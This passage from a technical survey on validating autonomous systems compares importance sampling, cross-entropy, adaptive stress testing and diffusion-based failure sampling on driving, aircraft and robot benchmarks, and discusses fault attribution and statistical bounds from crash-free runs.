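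The study ran ten trials of each method on each system, with 50,000 simulations per trial, and compared the results with an estimate from 10 million direct Monte Carlo runs. The table gives the average error and the spread between trials.

| System | Failure probability | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
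| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method gave about half the true failure probability every time. Direct Monte Carlo estimates varied widely because each trial contained one failure on average, and often none. A tester without the 10 million reference runs would probably have trusted the cross-entropy method more because its ten answers agreed, but estimates can also agree because they all miss the same failure region.

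The state-dependent proposal in the last column chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. It uses a neural network much as Koren and colleagues did for AST, except that the network sets the covariance of the normal distribution as well as the mean. For the pendulum, it learned to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, so the early random torques decide which way a run will fall. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step:

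w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ),

where d is the disturbance model for one step.

Training the network requires examples of failures, which are scarce at first. The method keeps a set of runs and proposes replacements drawn from the current network. It multiplies each run's weight by a smooth score that rises from near 0 for safe runs to near 1 for failures, then accepts a replacement with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two runs' adjusted weights. A run that only comes close to failing can therefore stay in the set and help train the network. The method then fits the network to the updated set and repeats the cycle.

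The reference values have errors too. For the pendulum, 10 million runs contain about 200 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so an average error of 4% is indistinguishable from zero. The network also produces only one bell curve for each state, so if two kinds of failure began in the same state and needed opposite disturbances from the start, it could miss one of them, as the simpler method did.

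### Guarding against a missed region

A mixture proposal draws from several distributions, each of which can cover a different region. The cross-entropy method can fit all of them together, as Miller, Corcoran and Schneider do in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021). Adding a second normal distribution centered slightly below −3.2 would almost completely solve the toy problem. But the tester must either know that there is a failure region there or start with enough distributions, spread widely enough, for one of them to reach it.

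Mixing the disturbance model p into the proposal requires no such knowledge. If 90% of the 100,000 draws come from the narrow proposal at 3.005 and 10% from p, the density of the mixture is never less than 0.1 p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. The 10,000 draws from p will include about seven failures below −3.2, each with a weight of 10, which brings the estimate close to the true value on average. The standard error is now about 36% rather than 1.6%, but it describes the real uncertainty.

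Uesato and colleagues recommend something similar. They run direct Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling and use the direct Monte Carlo estimate if that method finds at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs. Neither version can reliably detect a region that direct Monte Carlo is unlikely to reach with its share of the runs. If the region below −3.2 had a probability of one in a million, 10,000 draws from p would have a 1% chance of finding it, and a tester who missed it would again report a small error.

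Some testers cap the weights at a maximum value. This makes the estimate more stable but can only lower it, and underestimating risk is dangerous. In the mixture above, a cap of 1 would reduce the weight of each of the seven failures from the lower region to a tenth of its original value, and the estimate would fall to about 15% of the true probability.

Another approach is to estimate an upper bound on P. If the tester can identify a set that certainly contains every failure, the probability of that set is at least P. For example, if the toy system is known to be safe for gusts between −3 and 3, P is at most 0.0027. This bound is 3.7 times the true value, but it does not understate the risk. Arief and colleagues have proposed estimators of this kind. The set is difficult to justify for a black box, because safe runs show only that the disturbances tested are safe. One possible justification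 is that disturbances can be ordered by danger. If a car cutting in at a smaller gap is never less dangerous, all else being equal, then one safe run at 10 meters rules out failures at every larger gap.

### Long runs and unstable weights

A wide proposal works well with one disturbance but not with hundreds. Suppose a run has 300 independent standard normal disturbances, and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.2. If none of them affects whether the system fails, the shifts don't help find failures, but each still multiplies the weight by a random factor. Together, these factors multiply the average squared weight by e^(300 × 0.04), or about 163,000. A few runs then dominate the estimate, which is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Chan and Kroese warn in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that this problem can make the cross-entropy method unreliable in high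 dimensions.

The first large tests on automated driving had to deal with unstable importance weights. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a car on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road, then fitted a distribution to the networks' weights so that each simulation could draw a different driving style. Each run had about 500 random values, of which 404 were weights in the last layer of the driver network. The others set the starting positions, directions and speeds. To keep the importance weights stable, they let the proposal shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01.

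They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The resulting proposal boxed in the car under test and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, because the simulator calculated the time to collision from the car's center, which is nearer to the sides than to the ends.

The table compares the cross-entropy method with direct Monte Carlo for two driving systems. The first steered mainly by lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and the second also used camera images. The figures are dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

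| System and threshold | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
| Lidar, 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Lidar, 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 |
| Lidar, 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera, 0.22 | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 2 |
| Camera, 0.23 | 21 ± 6 | 13 ± 3 |
| Camera, 0.24 | 43 ± 9 | 19 ± 3 |
| Camera, 0.25 | 68 ± 11 | 45 ± 14 |

For lidar, direct Monte Carlo used 1.3 million runs and the cross-entropy method drew 100,000 from its final proposal. For the camera system, each method used 50,000. The weighted estimate is lower than the direct one in seven of the eight rows, by about 2.5 standard errors in two of them. The rows for each system come from the same simulations, so they are not independent evidence, and chance could explain some of the pattern. But the weighted estimates would also tend to be low if the proposal missed some kinds of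 dangerous run or the sample happened to omit a few runs with large weights.

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speedup of 2 to 20 times over direct Monte Carlo, excluding the simulations used to fit the proposal. For lidar, fitting took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, or 500,000 in all. If direct Monte Carlo had used the same total of 600,000 runs, its standard errors would have been smaller than those of the cross-entropy method at all four thresholds. For the camera system, fitting took 20,000 simulations, and the cross-entropy method keeps its advantage at three of the four thresholds. The simulations used for fitting would matter less for rarer events, where direct Monte Carlo needs far more runs.

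### Changing only the moments that matter

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) leaves the distribution of most random values unchanged. The surrounding cars follow a model of ordinary driving nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous maneuver with a probability set by a trained neural network. At every other moment q equals p, so the ratio is 1 and adds no noise to the weight.

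The network learns from a reward that is zero for a run without a crash and strongly negative for a crash with a large importance weight. This favors proposals that give a low-variance estimate. Feng and colleagues delete the moments when no crash is close, which would otherwise swamp the training with irrelevant data, and join up the critical moments that remain. In one test this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

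Feng and colleagues also found that when the training runs came from the proposal the network was still learning, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but crash rate estimates made with the finished proposal were too low. This is probably because once a proposal stops producing some kind of crash, training no longer penalizes it for missing that kind. They therefore drew the training runs from a separate, fixed distribution.

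Their main simulation covers 400 meters of a two-lane highway, where the car under test crashes about once in 6 million runs. Direct Monte Carlo would need 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate with a 90% confidence interval of ±30%. Importance sampling needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar for a simulated roundabout in Germany and about 940-fold for 25 km trips. These figures exclude the simulations used for training.

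Feng and colleagues checked the highway result against 234 million direct Monte Carlo runs, and the two crash rates agreed. At that rate, the direct runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison has a standard error of at least 16%. The agreement rules out a large error like the one in the pendulum study, but the comparison is too imprecise to reveal a missed kind of crash that accounted for 5% of the total.

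They then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks. A simulator generated the other cars and fed them to the real car's software as though they were on the track. The estimates reached the same ±30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where direct Monte Carlo would have needed over 20 million. Nobody can run that many track tests, so there is no independent check on whether the proposal covered all the ways this car can crash.

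### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated race car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, which gave too few failures to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often during training, so Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a network that predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition.

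The prediction only needs to be proportional to the true failure probability. If it is ten times too high everywhere, the proposal is the same. To draw from the proposal, the program picks a starting condition at random from the disturbance model and accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability. It repeats this until it accepts one, then runs the agent. Rejected conditions take almost no computation, because only the prediction network has to process them.

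| | Race car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure: random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure: guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability: direct Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure probability: importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the number needed to estimate how often failures happen by a factor of only 34. A search can concentrate on the worst known starting condition, whereas estimating the failure rate requires sampling all the conditions that contribute to the risk.

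The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how earlier versions failed. If late training introduced a new weakness, the predictor would rate the starting conditions that trigger it as safe, and the proposal would rarely include them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would then often be too low. They reduce this risk for the humanoid by having the predictor give higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. They take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the proposal covers the failures well, but they could measure that accuracy only because they also ran direct Monte Carlo for 5 million episodes with the car and 20 million with the humanoid.

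They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of direct Monte Carlo, 36 of the versions had never failed, so that method could not rank them. Importance sampling led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

### Building a model of the failure region

When each simulation is expensive, the tester may be able to afford only a few hundred. Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues developed, fits a Gaussian process to the outcomes so far, even if the simulator reports only whether each run failed. The fitted model predicts which disturbances fail. In each round, the method picks three new ones to simulate:

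- one where the model is uncertain, to find new failure regions;
- one near the predicted boundary of a failure region, to locate the boundary more exactly;
- one from inside a predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to p.

After the last round, the program evaluates the fitted model instead of the simulator at many points (250,000 in a problem with two disturbances) and adds up the weights of the points the model classifies as failures.

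Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft approaches to land. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and generated the images with a flight simulator. The network failed on 571 of 999 images, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random draws would have produced about six failures. The researchers had no independent measurement of the network's failure probability, so the accuracy of this estimate is unknown.

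In a test problem with two separate failure regions, the error after 90 simulations depended on how the points were chosen. Choosing only points near predicted boundaries gave an average error of 94%, because the method kept refining one region. Drawing only from predicted failure regions gave 22%, and choosing only uncertain points, which spreads the simulations out, gave 4.4%. Combining all three criteria gave 3.6%.

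Exploration can miss small failure regions. The strip in the toy problem is only 0.01 wide, so a fitted model could easily classify it as safe because the points around it are safe. Even a perfect model might not help, because 500 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5 are 0.02 apart and could all miss the strip. Since the final sum uses the model's classifications, its statistical error does not include the chance that the model is wrong. The computing time for an ordinary Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so the method suits problems with few disturbances.

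Later work has tried to make proposals more flexible. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between a complicated distribution and a simple one. The method adapts the proposal in the simple space, where an awkwardly shaped failure region may be easier to cover, and then transforms each draw back into a disturbance. Warner and colleagues' 2026 trucking study combines importance sampling with principal component analysis, which describes many correlated variables by a few combinations of them. Diffusion models, covered in the next section, can represent several separate kinds of failure at once. A more flexible proposal can fit several failure regions, but only by learning from runs that reached them.

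## Finding likely and varied collisions in automated driving

Koren and colleagues brought AST from aircraft to cars. Their test car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road. It runs the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. They adapted the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car normally stops at the crosswalk but ignores anyone still on the curb.

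At each time step, the search chooses, for each pedestrian, two values for acceleration and four for measurement errors. The disturbance model centers all six on zero, so each pedestrian is most likely to walk in a straight line at a steady speed, and the sensor is most likely to make no errors.

The table gives the total reward of the best collision from each start. Values closer to zero mean smaller disturbances.

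| Start | Tree search | Tree search, sensor errors set to zero | Neural network | At fault, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the center of the lane | −131 | −71 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the center of the lane | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 | Pedestrian |

In the first row, the sensor noise discussed earlier accounts for most of the gap between the two methods.

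In the second row, a pedestrian who keeps walking reaches the car's path just as the car arrives. The car reacts only when the pedestrian steps into the road, which is too late. Koren and colleagues suggest the car should also watch people approaching the curb. This was the only one of the three collisions that gave a designer something to fix. Finding it hardly needed a search, since a run with no disturbances should end the same way. In the other two collisions, a pedestrian turns toward the car and walks into its path.

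### Collisions the car could not have avoided

AST returned those two collisions because it counted every collision as a failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, narrow the definition with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS calculates a minimum safe distance. For a car at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, it is

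d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here ρ is the response time, a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the braking that RSS then expects of it, and B is the hardest braking possible for the car in front. At 25 miles per hour, with a stationary obstacle ahead and braking at 0.7 g, the safe distance is about 9 meters if the response time is zero and about 22 meters if it is one second.

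A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. If the distance ahead became too short last, the car must brake. If the sideways distance did, the car must stop moving sideways toward the other party. Under RSS, any other response is improper.

Corso and colleagues count a collision as a failure only if the car behaves improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They also score safe runs by this fraction instead of by the distance to the pedestrian. The published formula subtracts the fraction, which would steer the search toward proper driving, so the sign is presumably a misprint. They trained one network with the original reward and another with the new one, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car.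 With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Whether the car is judged at fault depends on the parameters. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 meters ahead and the car takes half a second to start braking. The car is at fault if the allowed response time is zero, as in this study, but not if it is one second.

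In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge fault by replaying the collision with a different driver. The other vehicle repeats its recorded path, and a model of a "careful and competent driver" controls the tested car's speed. That standard comes from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the collision, the tested system should have avoided it too, so the collision counts against it. The table shows the percentage of collisions that counted against the system, for four programs that generate dangerous traffic and three models of a good driver. CARS is Xiao and colleagues' own program.

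| Program | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |

An engineer using STRIVE would have to set aside more than nine in ten of its collisions. The three models also classify some collisions differently, and only 73.8% of the CARS collisions counted against the system under all three. The models can brake but not steer, so a collision that a good driver would have avoided by steering counts as unavoidable. This may partly explain why the share of CARS collisions that counted against the system under the UN model fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

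Simpler tests use only the geometry of the collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 meters of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. It describes the result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, normally treats a stationary car as not at fault, but it counts any contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, as the car's fault. The car is therefore at fault even if a pedestrian walks into it while it is stopped, an event that Corso and colleagues treat as unavoidable. A count of "at-fault collisions" is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to assign fault.

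### Searches that return the same failure

Even when the car is at fault, 25 near copies of one collision tell an engineer little more than the first. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, where a mode is one kind of failure. Corso and colleagues counter it with a second change to the reward, a bonus for failures that differ from those the search has already found. They cut each path into the same number of segments, take the center of each segment, and average the distances between matching centers:

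D = (1/n) Σ ‖cᵢ − c′ᵢ‖.

The bonus is proportional to the average of D over the stored failures. The test scenario had two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side, and a failure meant coming too close. A tree search returned 25 failures with each reward.

| Kind of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the front car | 25 | 15 |
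| Front car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car comes too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the front car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then approached the car. With the bonus, the search also found two other kinds of failure, both of which may indicate faults in the driving policy. But the pedestrian still caused most of the failures, because Corso and colleagues tested this reward separately from the RSS one and left combining them to future work. The bonus also depends only on the paths of the cars and people, so the search gets a large bonus for finding the same fault in two places but none for finding a different fault that produces the same path.

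*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, finds the same narrowing in searches that do not use AST. It tests Apollo 7.0, Baidu's driving software. An older search tool, AV-Fuzzer, repeatedly mutates the traffic runs that come closest to a collision, so its later runs descend from a few similar ones. Another tool, MOSAT, mutates whole maneuvers. Chen and colleagues first look for runs with many conflicts, in which two vehicles are due at the same spot within three seconds of each other. They then adjust the other vehicles' speeds to turn the conflicts into collisions. Each method had 1,600 search steps on a straight road, and the table gives averages over three repetitions.

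| | Chen and colleagues' method | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The first two methods would rate as equal by number of collisions, although one found twice as many types. When Chen and colleagues removed the conflict stage, they found 197 collisions of seven types. Their full method's lead over MOSAT is less certain, because its three repetitions found between nine and 12 types, and they defined the types themselves.

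Another way to get variety is to start from many different safe runs. Foresee, the tool that Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) present in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searches such runs for moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path. It restarts the simulation shortly before such a moment and gives the nearest vehicle a different model or a new steering angle. In experiments with 34,416 simulations, it exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, and 129% more than choosing the moments at random. But Foresee draws the new steering angle from the simulator's full range, so some of these failures may be vehicles swerving into the car at the last moment. Neither Foresee nor Chen and colleagues' method uses a disturbance model, so an engineer can't use either to determine which of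 its collisions are likely.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* to find failures that are both likely and varied. DiFS is designed to draw failures in proportion to their probability under the disturbance model, that is, from the ideal proposal q* described in the previous section. It approximates q* with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators.

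Training starts from examples, which here are sequences of disturbances. The program adds a little random noise to each example, over and over, until only noise is left:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ z,

where z is standard normal noise and βₖ sets the amount added at step k. The network learns to undo these steps one at a time. Starting from fresh noise, it can then work backward to a new sequence that resembles the examples. Different starting noise can lead to very different sequences, so one model can represent several separate kinds of failure. In DiFS the network also takes a robustness value as input, so the tester can request a sequence that should bring the system within a given distance of failure.

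1. Draw a batch of sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the network on the sequences and their robustness.
2. Set a threshold so that the least safe 30% or 50% of the runs fall below it.
3. Request new sequences, with robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate them and record the robustness they actually produce.
5. Add them to the stored runs and retrain the network on all stored runs below the threshold.
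6. Lower the threshold to match the least safe part of the new batch, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method but has no importance weights. In principle it doesn't need them, because asking the network for dangerous runs more often changes the number of runs at each level of robustness, but not which disturbances are typical at that level. This holds only if the network has learned each level correctly, and its mistakes in one round become training examples for the next.

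Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, giving each method the same number of simulations. The cross-entropy method used a mixture of two normal distributions. To check the results, they collected 1,000 failures for each problem by direct Monte Carlo. For a simulated lunar lander, which fails about once in 1.8 million runs, this took two billion simulations and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is the share of a problem's 1,000 Monte Carlo failures that are close to a failure generated by the method being tested.

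| Problem and method | New runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander, AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 ground avoidance, DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground avoidance, AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 ground avoidance, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, AST produced failures more often than DiFS but found almost none of the variety of possible failures. The comparison is a little unfair to AST, which is not designed for coverage.

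In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to varying starting positions. In their test scenario, a car crosses a four-way intersection with errors in its view of one other vehicle. They trained a separate model for each road that vehicle could come from, and measured the true failure probability with up to 707 million Monte Carlo runs.

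| Other vehicle comes from | Failure probability | Diffusion: runs that fail | Cross-entropy: runs that fail | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0% | 80% | none |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 1.3% | 90% | 48% |

Diffusion sampling produced collisions most often when the other vehicle came from the south, where they are rarest, and least often when it came from the north, where they are about 500 times as common. As in the flight management test, the share of a search's runs that fail does not show how often the system fails.

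From the north, samples from the cross-entropy method produced failures almost three times as often as those from diffusion, but covered about half as many of the true failures. Wang and colleagues point out that a search can raise its failure rate by concentrating on a few reliable failures. From the west, even diffusion sampling missed more than half of the true failures. A tester without the 50 million Monte Carlo runs used for comparison could not have calculated the coverage, and so would not have known how much the search had missed.

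### A commercial trucking planner

Most of these tests used simple driver models. Warner and colleagues applied AST and DiFS to a commercial planner for automated trucks. The trucking company Torc Robotics supported the work, and three of the researchers work there. The planner picks a path according to a hierarchy of rules, refines it for safety and comfort, and has safety overrides. The researchers treated it as a black box.

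In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They are assumed to follow a normal distribution that widens with distance, an assumption examined in a later section. The search cannot make the other vehicle swerve, which rules out the most obvious kind of unavoidable collision.

With errors drawn at random, the IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000, which took 26 hours to simulate. (A later section works out what this implies about its failure probability.) The directed searches did find collisions:

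| | Direct Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training runs with a collision | | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Test runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood, test runs | | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed, test runs | | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision, test runs | | $0.02 | $0.52 |

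AST produced about 30 times as many collisions, but with much less likely sensor errors. The gap of about 1,380 in log-likelihood corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁵⁹⁹. Differences in run length can account for some of this gap, because each run's log-likelihood is summed only up to the collision. Warner and colleagues describe the DiFS collisions as about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs. This comparison slightly favors DiFS, because the Monte Carlo totals cover the whole simulation and so include more steps.

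Some of the contrast between AST and DiFS may come from the settings. Before the main test, Warner and colleagues tried 15 configurations of AST with 300 runs each, which adds 4,500 runs to AST's budget. With the default configuration, 96% of runs crashed. With a learning rate about three times higher or six times lower, only 3% crashed, and the average log-likelihoods were −1,186 and −1,885, on either side of the DiFS average. Versions of AST that were less effective at causing collisions therefore gave results much like those of DiFS, at least in crash rate and average log-likelihood.

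### Why 94.6% and 3.1% are not crash rates

The same planner, in the same scenario, crashed in 0%, 3.1% or 94.6% of runs, depending on how the program chose the sensor errors. Only the Monte Carlo runs drew the errors from the disturbance model. The other two percentages measure how often the searches caused a crash after learning to choose the errors. To estimate a failure probability from them, a tester would need each run's importance weight, which Warner and colleagues do not calculate.

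Even a correct failure probability for this scenario would apply only when a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, because that happens in every simulated run. A crash rate per mile on the road would also depend on how often vehicles cut in, how closely they do so, and what goes wrong in all the other situations a truck meets.

### Unavoidable collisions and planner failures

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions in the 300 DiFS test runs by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. They classed four as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², which is more than the truck's brakes can deliver. They classed the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

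When one vehicle is following another, the required deceleration is usually calculated as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a 10-meter gap requires 5 m/s² and a 5-meter gap requires 10 m/s². The requirement grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so every collision of this type becomes "unavoidable" just before contact. The five collisions that never crossed the threshold presumably involved contact from the side.

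Collisions that did cross the threshold for "unavoidable" crossed it 0.23 seconds before impact on average, whereas the near-miss warning came 2.24 seconds before. The label therefore describes only the last fraction of a second, and a truck that had detected the other vehicle in the right place might have braked in time. "Planner failure" is also a doubtful label when the planner was working from false positions. To separate planning errors from position errors, one could replay each collision with a reference driver, as Xiao and colleagues do, once with the false positions and once with the true ones.

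### Grouping the failures

Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for shared patterns in 300 AST collisions, because an engineer can't tell what is wrong from a list of collisions that each have their own sequence of sensor errors. PCA treats each sequence as a list of numbers and finds the patterns over time that account for most of the differences between sequences. If all the failures had the same error in the last second and differed only in its size, one pattern would describe them all.

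Warner and colleagues kept the first few patterns, sorted the results into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of sensor errors, called an "eigenfailure". In matrix form, the failures D become D* = DVₖ, where the columns of Vₖ are the first k patterns, and the reconstruction is D*Vₖᵀ + μ, where μ is the average sequence. An engineer can then replay three sequences instead of 300. These three sequences caused collisions every time the researchers applied them to the same scenario and to similar ones.

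The patterns had their largest values just before the collision, so that is when the truck depends most on accurate positions. Errors along the road varied more between failures than sideways errors did. The first three patterns explained only 40% of the variance, so the typical sequences leave out much of the detail.

AST also added unnecessary errors to the right before the errors to the left that caused the collisions. The errors to the right made the whole sequence less likely, so a search for the most likely failure should have removed them.

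The successful replays are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original AST errors already made a collision hard to avoid. When Warner and colleagues changed the cut-in distance by 5 meters in either direction, the trained AST policy still caused a collision in all 200 runs. The three clusters describe only the failures found by AST, which Warner and colleagues say is susceptible to mode collapse. They say the same analysis would work on DiFS failures, which were likelier and more varied, but the nine collisions in the test runs are too few to group reliably. At that rate, collecting 300 would take about 10,000 simulations, or roughly five days on the same setup.

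## What an unsuccessful search shows about risk

The commercial trucking planner did not crash in any of 2,000 random simulations, which might have seemed a good reason to call it safe in that scenario. Directed searches then found collisions in the same scenario. Anyone who argues from "no counterexample found" to "the risk is low" relies on four premises:

1. The safety property rules out the harm that matters. The pacemaker formula discussed earlier fails here, because a run with a five-second pause satisfies it.
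2. The disturbances that the search can choose include the ones that cause the important failures.
3. The simulator behaves like the real system and its surroundings.
4. If the system could fail in a way that matters, the search would probably have found a failure.

If the property is right and the simulator and choice of disturbances are sound, how strongly an unsuccessful search supports a claim of low risk depends on premise 4. The evidence for that premise depends on how the runs were chosen. The next section discusses the simulator and the choice of disturbances.

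### Independent random runs

If N runs are independent draws from the disturbance model, they are all safe with probability (1 − P)^N, as in the opening section. To get an upper bound on P, find the value at which a clean result would be a 5% event:

(1 − P)^N = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the trucking planner, 2,000 random runs without a crash give an upper bound of about 0.0015 on the crash probability, or one crash in 670 cut-ins. This is consistent with the collisions that the directed searches found, because the random runs show only that the planner probably crashes less often than this bound.

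Corso and colleagues give a looser bound for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[P ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2Np₀²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with N = 2,000 gives p₀ of about 0.03, which is 20 times higher than 0.0015. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it must hold for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, and rare failures vary much less. The bound also shrinks only with the square root of N, so reaching 0.0015 would take about 820,000 runs without a failure, or nearly 15 months on the setup that simulated 2,000 in 26 hours.

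The 95% figure means that if P were above 0.0015, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. This is different from a 95% probability that P is below 0.0015, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Corso and colleagues mention the Beta distribution as a way to represent such beliefs. If the tester starts by treating every value of P between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that P exceeds p after N clean runs is (1 − p)^(N+1), and the upper bound is almost exactly the same. But that starting point assumes a 50% probability that a commercial planner crashes in more than half of all cut-ins, which nobody believes. If the tester's earlier evidence was equivalent to 100,000 clean runs, 2,000 more would lower the bound only from 0.00003 to 0.000029.

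A clean result is also hard to get, even for a good system. Three million clean runs would show, at 95% confidence, that P is below one in a million. A system ten times safer than that would fail at least once in 26% of such tests. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Deciding to carry on only after seeing the failure weakens the test, because a system with a failure probability of exactly one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

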